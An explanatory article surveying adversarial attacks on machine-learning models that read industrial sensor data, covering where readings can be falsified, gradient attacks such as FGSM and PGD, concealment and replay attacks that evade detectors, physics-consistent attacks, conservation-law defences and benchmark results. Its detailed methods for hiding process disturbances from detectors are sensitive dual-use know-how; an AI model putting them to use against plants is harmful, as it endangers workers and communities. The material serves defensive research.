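# Adversarial attacks on industrial sensor data, and estimating the threat before AI is used in process control

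## How AI models use plant sensor data and how that data can be attacked

An adversarial attack on industrial sensor data is a deliberate change to a plant's readings that causes an AI model to give a wrong output while the readings still look normal. The subject combines two older fields, the security of industrial control systems, which are the computers and networks that run refineries, power stations and waterworks, and adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs and training data that someone has altered to make a model fail. Both matter to plant operators, who are connecting models to the same data that runs the plant. A model that works well on ordinary readings may still fail on readings that an attacker has chosen.

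### From the instrument to the model and back

A plant can control the water level in a tank without AI. A sensor measures the level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves and pumps. The PLC compares the value with a setpoint, the target it tries to hold, and opens a valve or starts a pump accordingly. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives cycle times for such control loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

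A supervisory system (SCADA) then collects data from the PLCs at fixed intervals, perhaps every five or sixty seconds, shows it to operators and passes it to a historian, a database of past readings. Each stream of readings or commands, such as the tank level or a valve position, is a channel. Most AI models take their input at about this level. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, places models that detect failing equipment at the SCADA level and models that predict maintenance needs at the historian. Some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models themselves. The model's output goes either to a screen, where an operator decides what to do, or straight into the control loop as a measurement or a setpoint.

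An attacker could alter the reading at several points on this path, and the choice of point decides who receives the false value.

| Where the change happens | What receives it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Between sensor and PLC | The PLC and everything above it | The PLC acts on a false level, and the model and operator receive the same false level |
| Inside the PLC | Valves and pumps | The process moves on wrong commands, even if every sensor is accurate |
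| Between PLC and SCADA system or model | The operator and the model | The PLC still controls on the true level, but nobody above it has the true picture |
| In the historian | Any model that learns from stored data | Nothing changes until a newly trained model goes into service |
| After the model | The operator or the PLC | The model is right, but its alarm or setpoint changes on the way |

Researchers differ over which of these points they assume the attacker controls. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attack detectors, places the attacker between the sensors and the PLCs. It excludes direct changes to valves and pumps because those often require a deep compromise of the PLC. *SRLR* (2025), a method that recovers a PLC's control rules from plant data, also covers tampering with the control logic and the PLC's outputs. An attacker who controls two points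 can use them together. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes earlier work on water distribution in which the attack changed the process by giving the PLC one false value and hid the change by giving the detector a different one.

Much of this is ordinary sabotage. NIST lists altered alarm thresholds and false information on operators' screens among the incidents any plant may face, with or without AI. An AI model adds a component that can fail because of a change in the data too small for an operator or a range check to detect.

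### What the models do

A fault-diagnosis model uses sensor data to decide whether a process has a fault and, if so, which one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko et al., 2024) describes the model as a function that takes the last *k* readings from each of *d* channels and gives a score to the normal state and to each known fault. The paper uses 52 channels and a window of 32 readings, so each decision is based on 1,664 numbers. If the model misses a fault, the plant keeps running in a disturbed state, and if it names the wrong fault, the maintenance crew works on the wrong equipment.

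An attack detector learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. If it misses an attack, the intruder can continue undisturbed. CISA warns that false alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators, leading to further mistakes.

A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure from quantities that are easy to measure. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that soft sensors are needed because a laboratory may sample product quality only once per eight-hour shift or once a day, while plant sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow continuously. Engineers first compare the soft sensor's estimates with the laboratory's results. If the estimates are accurate enough, the soft sensor becomes a measuring device in a control loop, where a wrong estimate can move a valve without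 a human decision. Lawrence and colleagues judge soft sensing to be the most widespread industrial use of machine learning in the process industries, although only 13 of the 534 publications they classified reported use in a plant.

Models for control or optimisation determine the setpoints or valve movements themselves, so their errors reach the process directly. Model predictive control, an established form, uses a model of the process to plan the next moves. Lawrence and colleagues note that its successful installations have so far relied mostly on physical equations. Learned versions remain rare outside research. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

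Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. False readings on the path above do not reach this system if it has its own sensors and no link to the control system, but some modern designs do link the two.

### Residuals, thresholds and error rates

Many attack detectors work by prediction. The model computes the value it expects on a channel, and the detector takes the residual, the difference between the reading and that expected value:

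r = |reading − expected value|

The detector raises an alarm when the residual *r* exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose the model expects a tank level of 0.80 m, the reading is 0.83 m and the threshold is 0.05 m. The residual is 0.03 m, so there is no alarm. Other detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and rebuilds them, and take the rebuilding error across the channels as the residual. In both designs, a false reading goes unnoticed as long as the residual stays below τ.

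A detector's performance can look very different depending on which of three figures is used to measure it. For example, a detector might check 10,000 readings taken one per minute, 500 of them during attacks. It raises an alarm on 400 of those 500 and on 95 of the 9,500 normal readings.

- Recall, the share of attack readings that it catches, is 400/500, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of normal readings that set it off, is 95/9,500, or 1%.
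- Accuracy, the share of all readings that it classifies correctly, is 9,805/10,000, or about 98%.

A detector that never raises an alarm would still score 95% accuracy on this data, with a recall of zero. Even a false-positive rate of 1% produces about fourteen false alarms per day of normal running. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate. A fair comparison measures each detector's recall at the same false-alarm rate, set to what operators will tolerate.

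### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that alters a model's output. If *f* is the model, *x* the true readings and δ the change, then

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δ| ≤ ε

Here |δ| is the largest change to any single reading, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. Researchers usually rescale each channel to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.1 allows each reading to shift by up to one tenth of its channel's original standard deviation.

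Suppose a model uses a reactor's temperature T and coolant flow F, both rescaled, and reports a cooling fault whenever 3T − 2F is greater than 1. If the true readings are T = 0.5 and F = 0.1, then 3T − 2F = 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the model correctly reports a fault. An attacker who can change each reading by up to ε = 0.1 lowers the temperature reading to 0.4 and raises the flow reading to 0.2. The result falls to 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the model no longer reports the fault. If one unit of T represents the temperature's normal variation of 2 °C, the attacker has changed the temperature reading by 0.2 °C.

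The attack depends on the direction of the change. Of the four ways to shift both readings by 0.1, only this one hides the fault. Each additional input lets the attacker move the score a little further in the same direction, whereas random errors largely cancel. In a linear model with 1,664 equally weighted inputs, a coordinated shift of ε in every input moves the score by 1,664 times ε times the weight, while random shifts of the same size typically move it by about 41 times ε times the weight. A model can therefore tolerate a good deal of sensor noise and still produce the wrong result after a much smaller deliberate change.

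Real models are not linear, but an attacker who can compute the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, can treat them as if they were over a short distance. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε on every input:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ loss(f(x), y))

where *y* is the correct answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time and clips the total change so that it stays within ε:

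x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip_ε { x′ᵢ + α · sign(∇ loss(f(x′ᵢ), y)) }

PGD takes more computation and usually finds more damaging changes. Both methods come from work on image classifiers, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

A soft sensor outputs a number, and nearly any change in the input shifts that number a little, so the useful measure of an attack is how far the estimate moves. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* (2022) applied adversarial attacks to industrial soft sensors. An earlier paper, *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), tested a network that estimates how much fuel an injector delivers. The test allowed changes of 1% to one sensor's readings and 0.1% to another's, in line with the noise in the real measurements.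 PGD raised the average relative error from 6.61% to 43.88%. Training the network on noisy data reduced the error under attack only to 33.38%.

The budget can also limit how many inputs change. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four networks that estimate pressure and flow throughout a simulated heat exchanger from 102 inputs. On clean data, the networks' error was about 1.5%. Changing one input within its physically allowed range pushed the error above 20% in 52 to 71% of test cases, depending on the network, but never above 40%. Changing three inputs pushed the most vulnerable network's error above 40% in 78% of cases. Random changes of the same size almost never succeeded. The study assumes the attacker can already corrupt the readings, so it measures the model's weakness but not how hard it is to get that access.

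### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

All the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a model that has already been trained. A poisoning attack alters the training data, so that the resulting model gives wrong outputs or fails to detect certain conditions. Plants are exposed to poisoning because their models become less accurate over time and are retrained. When a soft sensor's estimates drift away from laboratory results, engineers retrain it on recent data, and it learns from any false readings in the historian. Research has nonetheless concentrated on evasion, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026).

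Attacks also differ in how much the attacker needs to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe inputs and outputs. The attacker can still query the model repeatedly and adjust the input after each output, which recent methods can do in fewer than 1,000 queries. In a plant, though, each query means sending false readings to a live detector, and a failed one may set off the alarm. Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate the target, prepare the changes on it with FGSM or PGD, and then use them on the real model. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses, but training the surrogate requires data from the plant or one much like it.

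Researchers most often study attacks that aim to hide a disturbance. These concealment attacks make readings from a disturbed process look normal to the detector. The crudest of them is the replay attack, which sends earlier, normal readings in place of live ones and requires no knowledge of the model. An attacker may instead want to cause false alarms, so that operators who have chased many of them are slower to act on a real one. Ghosh and colleagues call this alert fatigue.

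The attacker's remaining aim is to steer the process. A falsely low temperature reading, for example, makes a controller add heat. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) discusses a staged attack in which a falsely high tank level leads the plant to drain the tank too far. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) formalizes the attacker's problem as pushing the reading of one critical sensor as high or as low as possible while changing at most *B* sensors and not triggering the detector. Avoiding an alarm complicates the attack because a false value on one channel can make an unaltered channel look wrong. The paper proves that finding the best such attack is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This gives a plant only limited protection because an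 attacker needs only a good solution, and the paper's own baseline detector remained quite vulnerable.

### The public datasets

Few operators publish data from their plants, so most experiments use the same handful of public datasets. The Tennessee Eastman Process (TEP) simulates a chemical plant. The version that Pozdnyakov and colleagues used has 100 runs for each of 28 faults, with 52 channels and 2,000 time steps per run. SWaT comes from a small working water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research, and it contains days of normal operation followed by days with staged attacks. WADI comes from the same university's water-distribution testbed. BATADAL, created for a competition between detection methods, simulates a water-distribution network with staged attacks.

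TEP contains faults but no attacks, so researchers must add the malicious changes themselves. The attacks in the three water datasets target the process and are not tuned to fool a particular model, so testing evasion on that data requires adding a second manipulation to the recorded one.

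## Why industrial sensor data differs from images

The formula f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with one budget ε for every input, comes from research on pictures, and some of its assumptions fail in a plant. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They started from an image *x* that a network classified correctly, with every pixel scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and searched for the smallest change *r* that would produce a chosen wrong label *l*:

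minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1 for every pixel

Changes of about 0.0065 per pixel led the image classifier AlexNet to label photographs of other things as ostriches. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet accuracy was still 51%.

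*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and fooled an image classifier with a per-pixel change of ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. FGSM shifts all pixels at once, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes. These experiments assume that the attacker can alter every pixel, that all pixels share one scale, and that a person looking at the image won't notice the change.

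Security researchers also found this weakness. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces the idea to earlier work on spam filters and credits a group around Battista Biggio with discovering it independently in 2013. The group's paper, posted later as *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), attacked a detector of malicious PDF files. An attacker can add content to a PDF but cannot safely remove any, and one addition may change several of the features the detector counts. Biggio and colleagues also noticed that following the gradient alone can produce inputs unlike any real file, where a surrogate model's score is unreliable, so they added a term that pulls the attack towards regions with many legitimate examples. Attacking a plant's sensor data is more like attacking this detector than like altering a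 photograph.

### Reach and scale

An image reaches a classifier as one file, whereas a plant's readings come from instruments connected to different PLCs. In a water network, the pumping station may be kilometres from the reservoir. The BATADAL water network has nine PLCs and 43 channels, so an intruder in one PLC controls only part of the data. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes three degrees of access. An attacker may read and change every channel, read every channel but change only some, or read and change only the channels of a single substation.

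In theory, an attack is much weaker when the attacker can alter only a few channels, because the effect of a coordinated shift grows with the number of inputs altered. In the fault-diagnosis model with 52 channels and 1,664 inputs, an attacker with four channels can alter only 128 inputs and moves the score one thirteenth as far. To compensate, the attacker would have to raise ε from 0.1 to 1.3 standard deviations, which an operator or a range check is more likely to catch. But real models weight some channels far more heavily than others. Erba and colleagues needed only 4 of WADI's 82 channels to cut a detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12, which suggests that the choice of channels can matter more than their number.

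An attacker confined to a few channels must also guess what the model receives on the others. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combines the known readings with many samples of the unknown ones from old data. It then searches for one change that fools the model on a large enough share of the combinations.

The channels also lack a common scale. SWaT records tank levels in millimetres and pressures in kilopascals, and about half of its 51 channels are states of pumps and valves, which nobody can shift by a tenth of a unit. Ghosh and colleagues give each channel *j* its own budget:

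ε_j = α × (highest reading on channel j − lowest reading on channel j)

With α = 0.05, an attack may shift a reading by 5% of its observed range, which is 0.2 m for a level that ranges over 4 m and 30 kPa for a pressure that ranges over 600 kPa. If a level normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 m but once moved by 2 m during a start-up, this budget allows a shift of 0.1 m, or five standard deviations. Two papers that both report ε = 0.05 may therefore describe attacks of very different strength if one scales by range and the other by standard deviation. To judge a budget, an engineer has to convert it into metres or kilopascals and compare it with the instrument's ordinary error.

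### Consistency over time

Unlike an image, each sensor reading is part of a sequence. If a thermometer jumps from 10 to 50 units in one step, to use an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a safety mechanism or an operator will probably react.

Models that work on windows of readings restrict the attacker further. If a window holds 32 readings and advances one step at a time, each reading appears in 32 successive windows. The attacker can choose a reading's false value only once, before most of the later readings exist, and a value that hides the disturbance in one window may expose it in the next. An experiment that alters each window separately overstates the threat because it lets the attacker give the same reading 32 different values, which is impossible in a real data stream.

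The attacker must also finish each calculation before the next reading is due. Erba and colleagues give 10 milliseconds as an example of a sampling interval, while Li and colleagues give 2 to 4 seconds for traditional SCADA systems in power grids. The slowest attack in Li and colleagues' two test systems took about 0.45 seconds. Computing time is therefore a weak obstacle at SCADA level, though it matters more inside fast control loops.

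### The tank balance

Physical laws tie channels to one another. Consider an illustrative tank with a floor area of 10 m², an inflow of 0.05 m³/s and an outflow of 0.03 m³/s. Its level has to satisfy

area × change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time

so in one minute it rises by (0.05 − 0.03) × 60 / 10 = 0.12 m. An attacker who wants to hide the rise might report a steady level. The two flow meters still show 0.02 m³/s more water entering than leaving, and a detector that expects the level to follow the flows finds a residual of 0.12 m after one minute. With a threshold of 0.05 m, the alarm sounds after 25 seconds.

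To remove the contradiction, the attacker has to falsify a flow meter as well, for example by reporting an inflow of 0.03 m³/s. This can create another contradiction upstream. If the water comes from another tank of the same size with no inflow of its own, that tank's level falls by 0.30 m a minute, while the false flow accounts for only 0.18 m. The attacker must keep falsifying channels until the remaining contradiction involves a quantity that nobody measures, so each additional instrument the attacker can't reach helps the defender.

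The balance constrains only how fast the level changes, so a constant error of 0.10 m goes undetected once it is in place, and only a second level gauge would reveal it. The balance check also has to tolerate meter errors. If it allows an imbalance of 0.001 m³/s, which is 2% of the inflow, the false level can drift from the true one by 0.006 m a minute, or 0.36 m in an hour. Adding up the imbalances over a longer period helps, but a slightly miscalibrated meter produces the same steady drift as an attack.

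The process also reacts to false data, which a photograph does not. Suppose a PLC holds the level at a setpoint of 2.00 m and an attacker gradually subtracts 0.10 m from the reading on its way to the PLC. The PLC lets in more water until the reading returns to 2.00 m and looks normal, but the true level is then 2.10 m. The only trace is an extra cubic metre of water in the flow records. In the image formula, *x* stays fixed while the attacker chooses δ, but here the earlier values of δ change the later values of *x*.

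Recorded datasets cannot show how a PLC would react to false readings. Ghosh and colleagues place their attacker between the sensors and the PLCs, but they alter recorded readings from SWaT and BATADAL, so the PLC in the recording never responds to the false values. Erba and colleagues alter only the copy of the data sent from the PLCs to the SCADA system. The PLCs would keep using the true readings during such an attack, so a recording is a fairer test of it.

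### Alarms in place of the human eye

In image research, a change usually counts as small if a person overlooks it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that this limit is realistic even for images. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film it off a screen, because viewers only want to follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues propose limits that depend on the situation. In some cases the input only has to look unsuspicious, and in others it has to keep a payload, as disguised malware must still work.

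In a concealment attack on a plant, the false readings must pass as normal while the disturbance continues. Nobody in the control room has the true readings for comparison, so the size of the difference between the true and false values matters little in itself. A replay attack, for example, can change a level reading by metres without triggering an alarm.

The attacker's altered data has to pass checks such as range limits, limits on the rate of change, comparisons between duplicate instruments and the attack detector's threshold. Li and colleagues describe systems that apply rules written by engineers and discard measurements that break them before any AI model receives the data. Duplicate instruments protect best when they connect to different PLCs, because the attacker then has to compromise both PLCs.

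The harm is also physical and usually takes time. An image attack succeeds with a single wrong label, but an attacker who wants the example tank to overflow may have to deceive the detector for many minutes, because hiding the level for ten seconds conceals a rise of only 2 cm. At one decision a second, the detector makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of missing the attack, the attack would go undetected for the whole hour only about 3% of the time. The attacker's real chances are better, because successive windows overlap and their results are far from independent. A late alarm also cannot undo any overflow that has already happened.

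### Two formulations of the attacker's problem

Erba and colleagues condensed these differences into four requirements for a concealment attack:

- **Limited channels (R1).** The attacker can manipulate only some of the channels, because the system is physically distributed.
- **Consistency (R2).** The false readings must keep the expected relationships over time and between channels. A value that is normal by itself can still be wrong in context, such as a steady level in a tank that is filling.
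- **A different target (R3).** Most image attacks lower the score of the correct class. Many attack detectors have no classes and raise an alarm when the rebuilding error is too large, so the attack must reduce that error.
- **Real time (R4).** The attacker must compute each change as the process runs. Unlimited computing time and one fixed change prepared for a static system are both unrealistic.

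They write the problem as

minimise (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))²

where x̂ᵢ is the value that the detector rebuilds for channel *i* from the altered data. The changes must stay on the channels within reach, the calculation must keep up with the process, and the detector must classify the result as safe. Nothing in this formula favours small changes. A large one is acceptable if it fits what the detector expects.

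The FEVA-ICS benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues keeps the aim of small changes from image research and adds conditions for plant data. *X* is a series of readings x₁ to x_T, δ is the series of changes to those readings, and *y* is 1 during an attack and 0 in normal operation.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| minimise ‖δ‖ₚ | Find the smallest change, by whichever measure of size *p* denotes |
| f(X + δ) = 0 if y = 1, and 1 if y = 0 | An attack passes as normal, or normal operation causes a false alarm |
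| xₜ + δₜ ∈ P(xₜ) for every time t | Each false reading lies in the range of physically valid values |
| ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₂ < 2s for every time t | The change varies smoothly, with *s* setting how fast it may move |
| δₜ⁽ʷ⁾ = δₜ⁽ʷ′⁾ if xₜ is in both windows w and w′ | A reading has the same false value in every window that contains it |

The smoothness condition includes a factor of 2 because the shift on a channel can change direction. If the shift can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, it can change by at most 2ε from one step to the next, so Ghosh and colleagues keep ε below *s*. Their query-based attack, CorrShift, goes further and adds a constant shift to each channel over a whole batch of readings, for example two minutes of data.

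The physical condition checks only that each reading is within its range, so a steady level in the filling tank would satisfy it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the whole physical system because it is complex and they lack the details. Their formulation also sets no time limit and allows an attacker to use readings that have not yet arrived. It covers the consistency of overlapping windows more precisely than Erba and colleagues do, but it omits their real-time requirement.

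### Attacks that obey physical laws

An attacker who knows the physical constraints can search among the changes that satisfy them. Li and colleagues use the example of three electric meters, where the current through meter 1 always equals the sum of the currents through meters 2 and 3. They write such laws as ΦM = c, where *M* holds the readings within the attacker's reach, the matrix Φ holds the coefficients and *c* holds constants. The true readings already satisfy the law, so the altered readings M + Δ satisfy it exactly when

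ΦΔ = 0

Adding 1 ampere to each of meters 2 and 3 and 2 amperes to meter 1 meets this condition, but adding 1 ampere to all three does not. The algorithm in *ConAML* follows the gradient for the readings that can vary freely and calculates the remaining readings from them. Some laws only set a limit, for instance that the flow before a junction must be at least as large as the combined flow in two metered branches. The algorithm then changes the readings freely until they would cross the limit, and after that only in directions parallel to it. When the laws are equations, a usable change exists whenever the attacker controls more channels than there are independent laws constraining them.

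The underlying idea is older than adversarial examples. Power-grid operators estimate the state *x* of the grid from measurements z = Hx + e, where *H* describes the network and *e* is the error, and they discard measurements with large residuals. As Li and colleagues recount, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 how an attacker who knows *H* can avoid this check. The attacker adds Hc to the measurements, which gives

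z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The operator's estimate shifts by *c*, and the residual does not change. *ConAML* adds a change that satisfies the same equations and also fools a learned detector.

Li and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated power grid and on SWaT's flow meters. In SWaT, the flow into a later stage cannot exceed the flow before it, two meters on the same line must roughly agree, and the sums of two pairs of flows must roughly match. All normal readings in the dataset satisfied these rules. The detector's accuracy was 97.2% before the attack. The table gives its accuracy under attack and the total size of the injected change.

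| Attacker | 2 meters altered | 5 meters altered | 7 meters altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, no physical rules | 0%, size 3.24 | 0%, size 2.85 | 0%, size 4.31 |
| Full knowledge, obeys the rules | 0%, size 0.74 | 0%, size 0.75 | 2%, size 1.05 |
| Knows only the altered meters, obeys the rules | 1.3%, size 0.31 | 2.3%, size 0.34 | 1.1%, size 0.41 |

When the attacker had full knowledge, the rules cut the injected change to about a quarter but barely improved detection. The smaller change is less misleading, which helps the defender, but the false flows also agree with one another, so neither an operator nor an engineer's rule detects a contradiction. Altering more meters did not always help the attacker, since each additional meter can bring further rules with it. In the power grid, an attacker who knew only the altered meters reduced accuracy to 4.3% by altering 13 meters, but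 only to 28.1% by altering 15.

An important weakness of the water test is that the detector learned to recognise normal readings with random noise added and did not learn from SWaT's staged attacks. The result shows that physical rules leave enough room to deceive such a model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether real sabotage of a treatment plant would go unnoticed.

### Conservation laws as a defence

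A defender can build the same laws into the detector. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on Melbourne's pedestrian counters. People who walk into a street junction must leave it, apart from those who use entrances such as stations and car parks. The detector's score combines the usual prediction residual with a second residual for violations of this law.

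The researchers then simulated an attacker with full knowledge who distorts the estimated flows as far as possible without an alarm. They ran the attack against detectors with and without the conservation term, at the same false-alarm rate, and calculated

attack margin = 1 − (worst distortion with the law / worst distortion without it)

With one compromised counter, the margin was 0.54, so the conservation law cut the worst distortion by slightly more than half. With a third of the counters compromised, the margin fell to 0.19, because an attacker who controls more counters can make the false readings more consistent with each other. When the researchers replaced the street map with a graph based only on distance, the margin fell to 0.09, so the benefit came from the conservation law and not simply from comparing nearby counters.

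These figures are estimates, because the search for the worst attack may not find it. They come from a city where counters cover only 1.18% of the walkable street segments. A process plant usually meters a larger share of its flows, which should make the balance check harder to evade, but the study did not test a plant. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues cite work on water networks by Albustami and Taha, in which attacks that respected hydraulic conservation persisted for long periods. The attackers needed only local knowledge of the sensors they targeted.

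### Learned correlations in place of physics

Writing the equations for a whole plant takes a lot of engineering work, so attackers and detectors often rely on patterns in past data. CorrShift, for example, calculates the correlation between each pair of channels, then shifts positively correlated channels in the same direction and negatively correlated channels in opposite directions.

Correlation can miss an exact physical law. Suppose a pump fills the example tank at a steady rate from 1 m to 3 m and then stops until the tank has drained steadily to 1 m again. The average level is 2 m both while the pump runs and while it is off, so the correlation between inflow and level is zero, even though the inflow determines whether the level rises or falls. The connection appears only when the flow is compared with the *change* in level. An attack based on the correlation between inflow and level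 would shift the level reading and leave the flow reading unchanged, and a detector based on the same correlation would miss the contradiction.

Neural networks can learn more complex relationships, but not necessarily the physical ones. Erba and colleagues trained an autoencoder to turn disturbed readings into normal-looking ones. When Li and colleagues tried this method on their simulated power grid, the neural network detector missed all of the false readings. But more than 90% of them violated the grid's equations, and the conventional residual check would have removed them.

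Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four published detectors for the same weakness. They distinguish spatial consistency (channels agree with each other at one moment) from temporal consistency (readings follow a plausible course over time). During recorded attacks, they replaced the readings with either the channel's long-run average or random noise with a suitable average and spread. A person could recognise these signals as false, whereas in image research people don't notice the manipulation.

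Three of the four detectors accepted such signals. One monitors a single tank level in SWaT, and its recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06 with either substitute. Another learns rules that connect events, such as a change in a pump's state, with sensor readings. Constant readings cut its recall from 0.47 to 0.0005, because a plant in which nothing happens triggers none of the rules. These detectors had already missed many of the original attacks.

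The fourth detector compares three channels with one another and with their values 100 steps later, and neither substitute reduced its recall. Erba and Tippenhauer then retrained it without the comparison over time, and separately with only one channel. In both cases, a constant value reduced recall to zero. The detector needed both comparisons to maintain its recall, although it also had the advantage of training on simulated attacks as well as normal data.

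Even this detector failed completely when the attacker replayed all three channels. Replayed readings satisfy every physical law because the plant produced them. They can conflict with current conditions only where the recording joins the live data or where a channel the attacker cannot alter shows something different. When the attacker could replay only two channels, recall was still 0.77. In larger water systems, Erba and colleagues found that replay failed to hide the disturbance when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the channels.

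## Benchmark tests of fault-diagnosis models

An attacker can aim for more wrong answers from a fault-diagnosis model, which chooses among many named conditions, than from an attack detector, which only separates normal from abnormal. Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured how easily fault-diagnosis models fail on the Tennessee Eastman Process (TEP), the simulated chemical plant with 52 channels and 28 faults. They trained three neural networks on windows of 32 readings. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with about 3.5 million parameters processes the whole window at once. A gated recurrent network (GRU) with 205,000 parameters reads the window one time step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) with 152,000 parameters slides filters along the time axis. Their accuracy on unaltered data was 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90, respectively.

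### Six attacks on three networks

Every attack could change each reading by at most ε, which ranged up to 0.3 standard deviations. The simplest attack added or subtracted ε at random. Four others used the network's internals. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, and PGD takes several. DeepFool finds the wrong diagnosis whose score is closest to that of the right one and changes the readings just enough for the wrong one to score higher. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The sixth attack ran FGSM on a surrogate MLP trained on the target's inputs and outputs, then gave the altered readings to the target.

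The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.03, followed by accuracy at ε = 0.30.

| Attack | MLP | GRU | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.88 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.40 | 0.83 / 0.42 |
| FGSM | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.31 |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.53 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| PGD | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.29 |
| DeepFool | 0.50 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.26 | 0.51 / 0.31 |
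| C&W | 0.50 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.19 |

Very small changes to the sensor data cause most of the errors. At ε = 0.03, every deliberate attack makes the networks misclassify about half of all windows, and raising ε to 0.3 adds fewer errors than the first 0.03 did.

The surrogate attack matters most to an operator because it does not require a copy of the plant's model. At the smallest budget, ε = 0.015, it was clearly weaker against the GRU, which kept an accuracy of 0.71 compared with 0.55 under direct FGSM. At ε = 0.03 the difference nearly disappeared. Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider this kind of attack the easiest to carry out and potentially the most dangerous. However, they trained their surrogate on data from a simulator that supplies 100 runs of every fault. An intruder who records a real plant's readings and diagnoses may wait years to see some faults even once, and a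 surrogate trained without those faults provides little information about how the target model recognises them.

Random noise of 0.06 standard deviations cut the GRU's accuracy to 0.54 and the TCN's to 0.55, which is surprising because random changes should largely cancel out. The scaling may explain the drop, because the data were standardized with the fault runs included, and a fault can push a channel far from its normal value. Suppose a tank level usually fluctuates by 0.5 percentage points, but its standard deviation across all runs is 10 points. Then ε = 0.06 means a shift of 0.6 points, which is more than the usual fluctuation. A budget that sounds small may therefore be quite visible on a steady channel. An ageing instrument can also add noise of this size, so the problem can arise without an attacker.

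### What a fall in accuracy means for a plant

Accuracy counts all wrong answers equally, although some do more harm in a plant than others. Suppose a test set has 3,000 normal windows and 7,000 that contain a fault, and an attack reduces accuracy to 0.50 by making the model misclassify 5,000 of the fault windows. If the model labels all 5,000 as normal, the faults are hidden. If it labels them as a different fault, operators still get an alarm every time. An attack could also produce the same accuracy by making the model misclassify normal windows as well, causing thousands of false alarms. The benchmark's attacks count as successful if they cause any wrong answer, so its figures give only an upper limit on how often they hid a fault.

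The attacker in the benchmark also has more freedom than most intruders would. Each attack can alter all 52 channels and computes a separate change for each overlapping window. The benchmark does not test whether the altered flows, levels and pressures are still consistent with one another. At ε = 0.03, many contradictions might be too small for a balance check to detect. This is much less likely at ε = 0.30, so the results for small budgets are more relevant.

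The data are recorded simulator runs, so the process never responds to a false reading or to an operator who acts on a false diagnosis. This limitation matters most if the false values also reach the PLCs.

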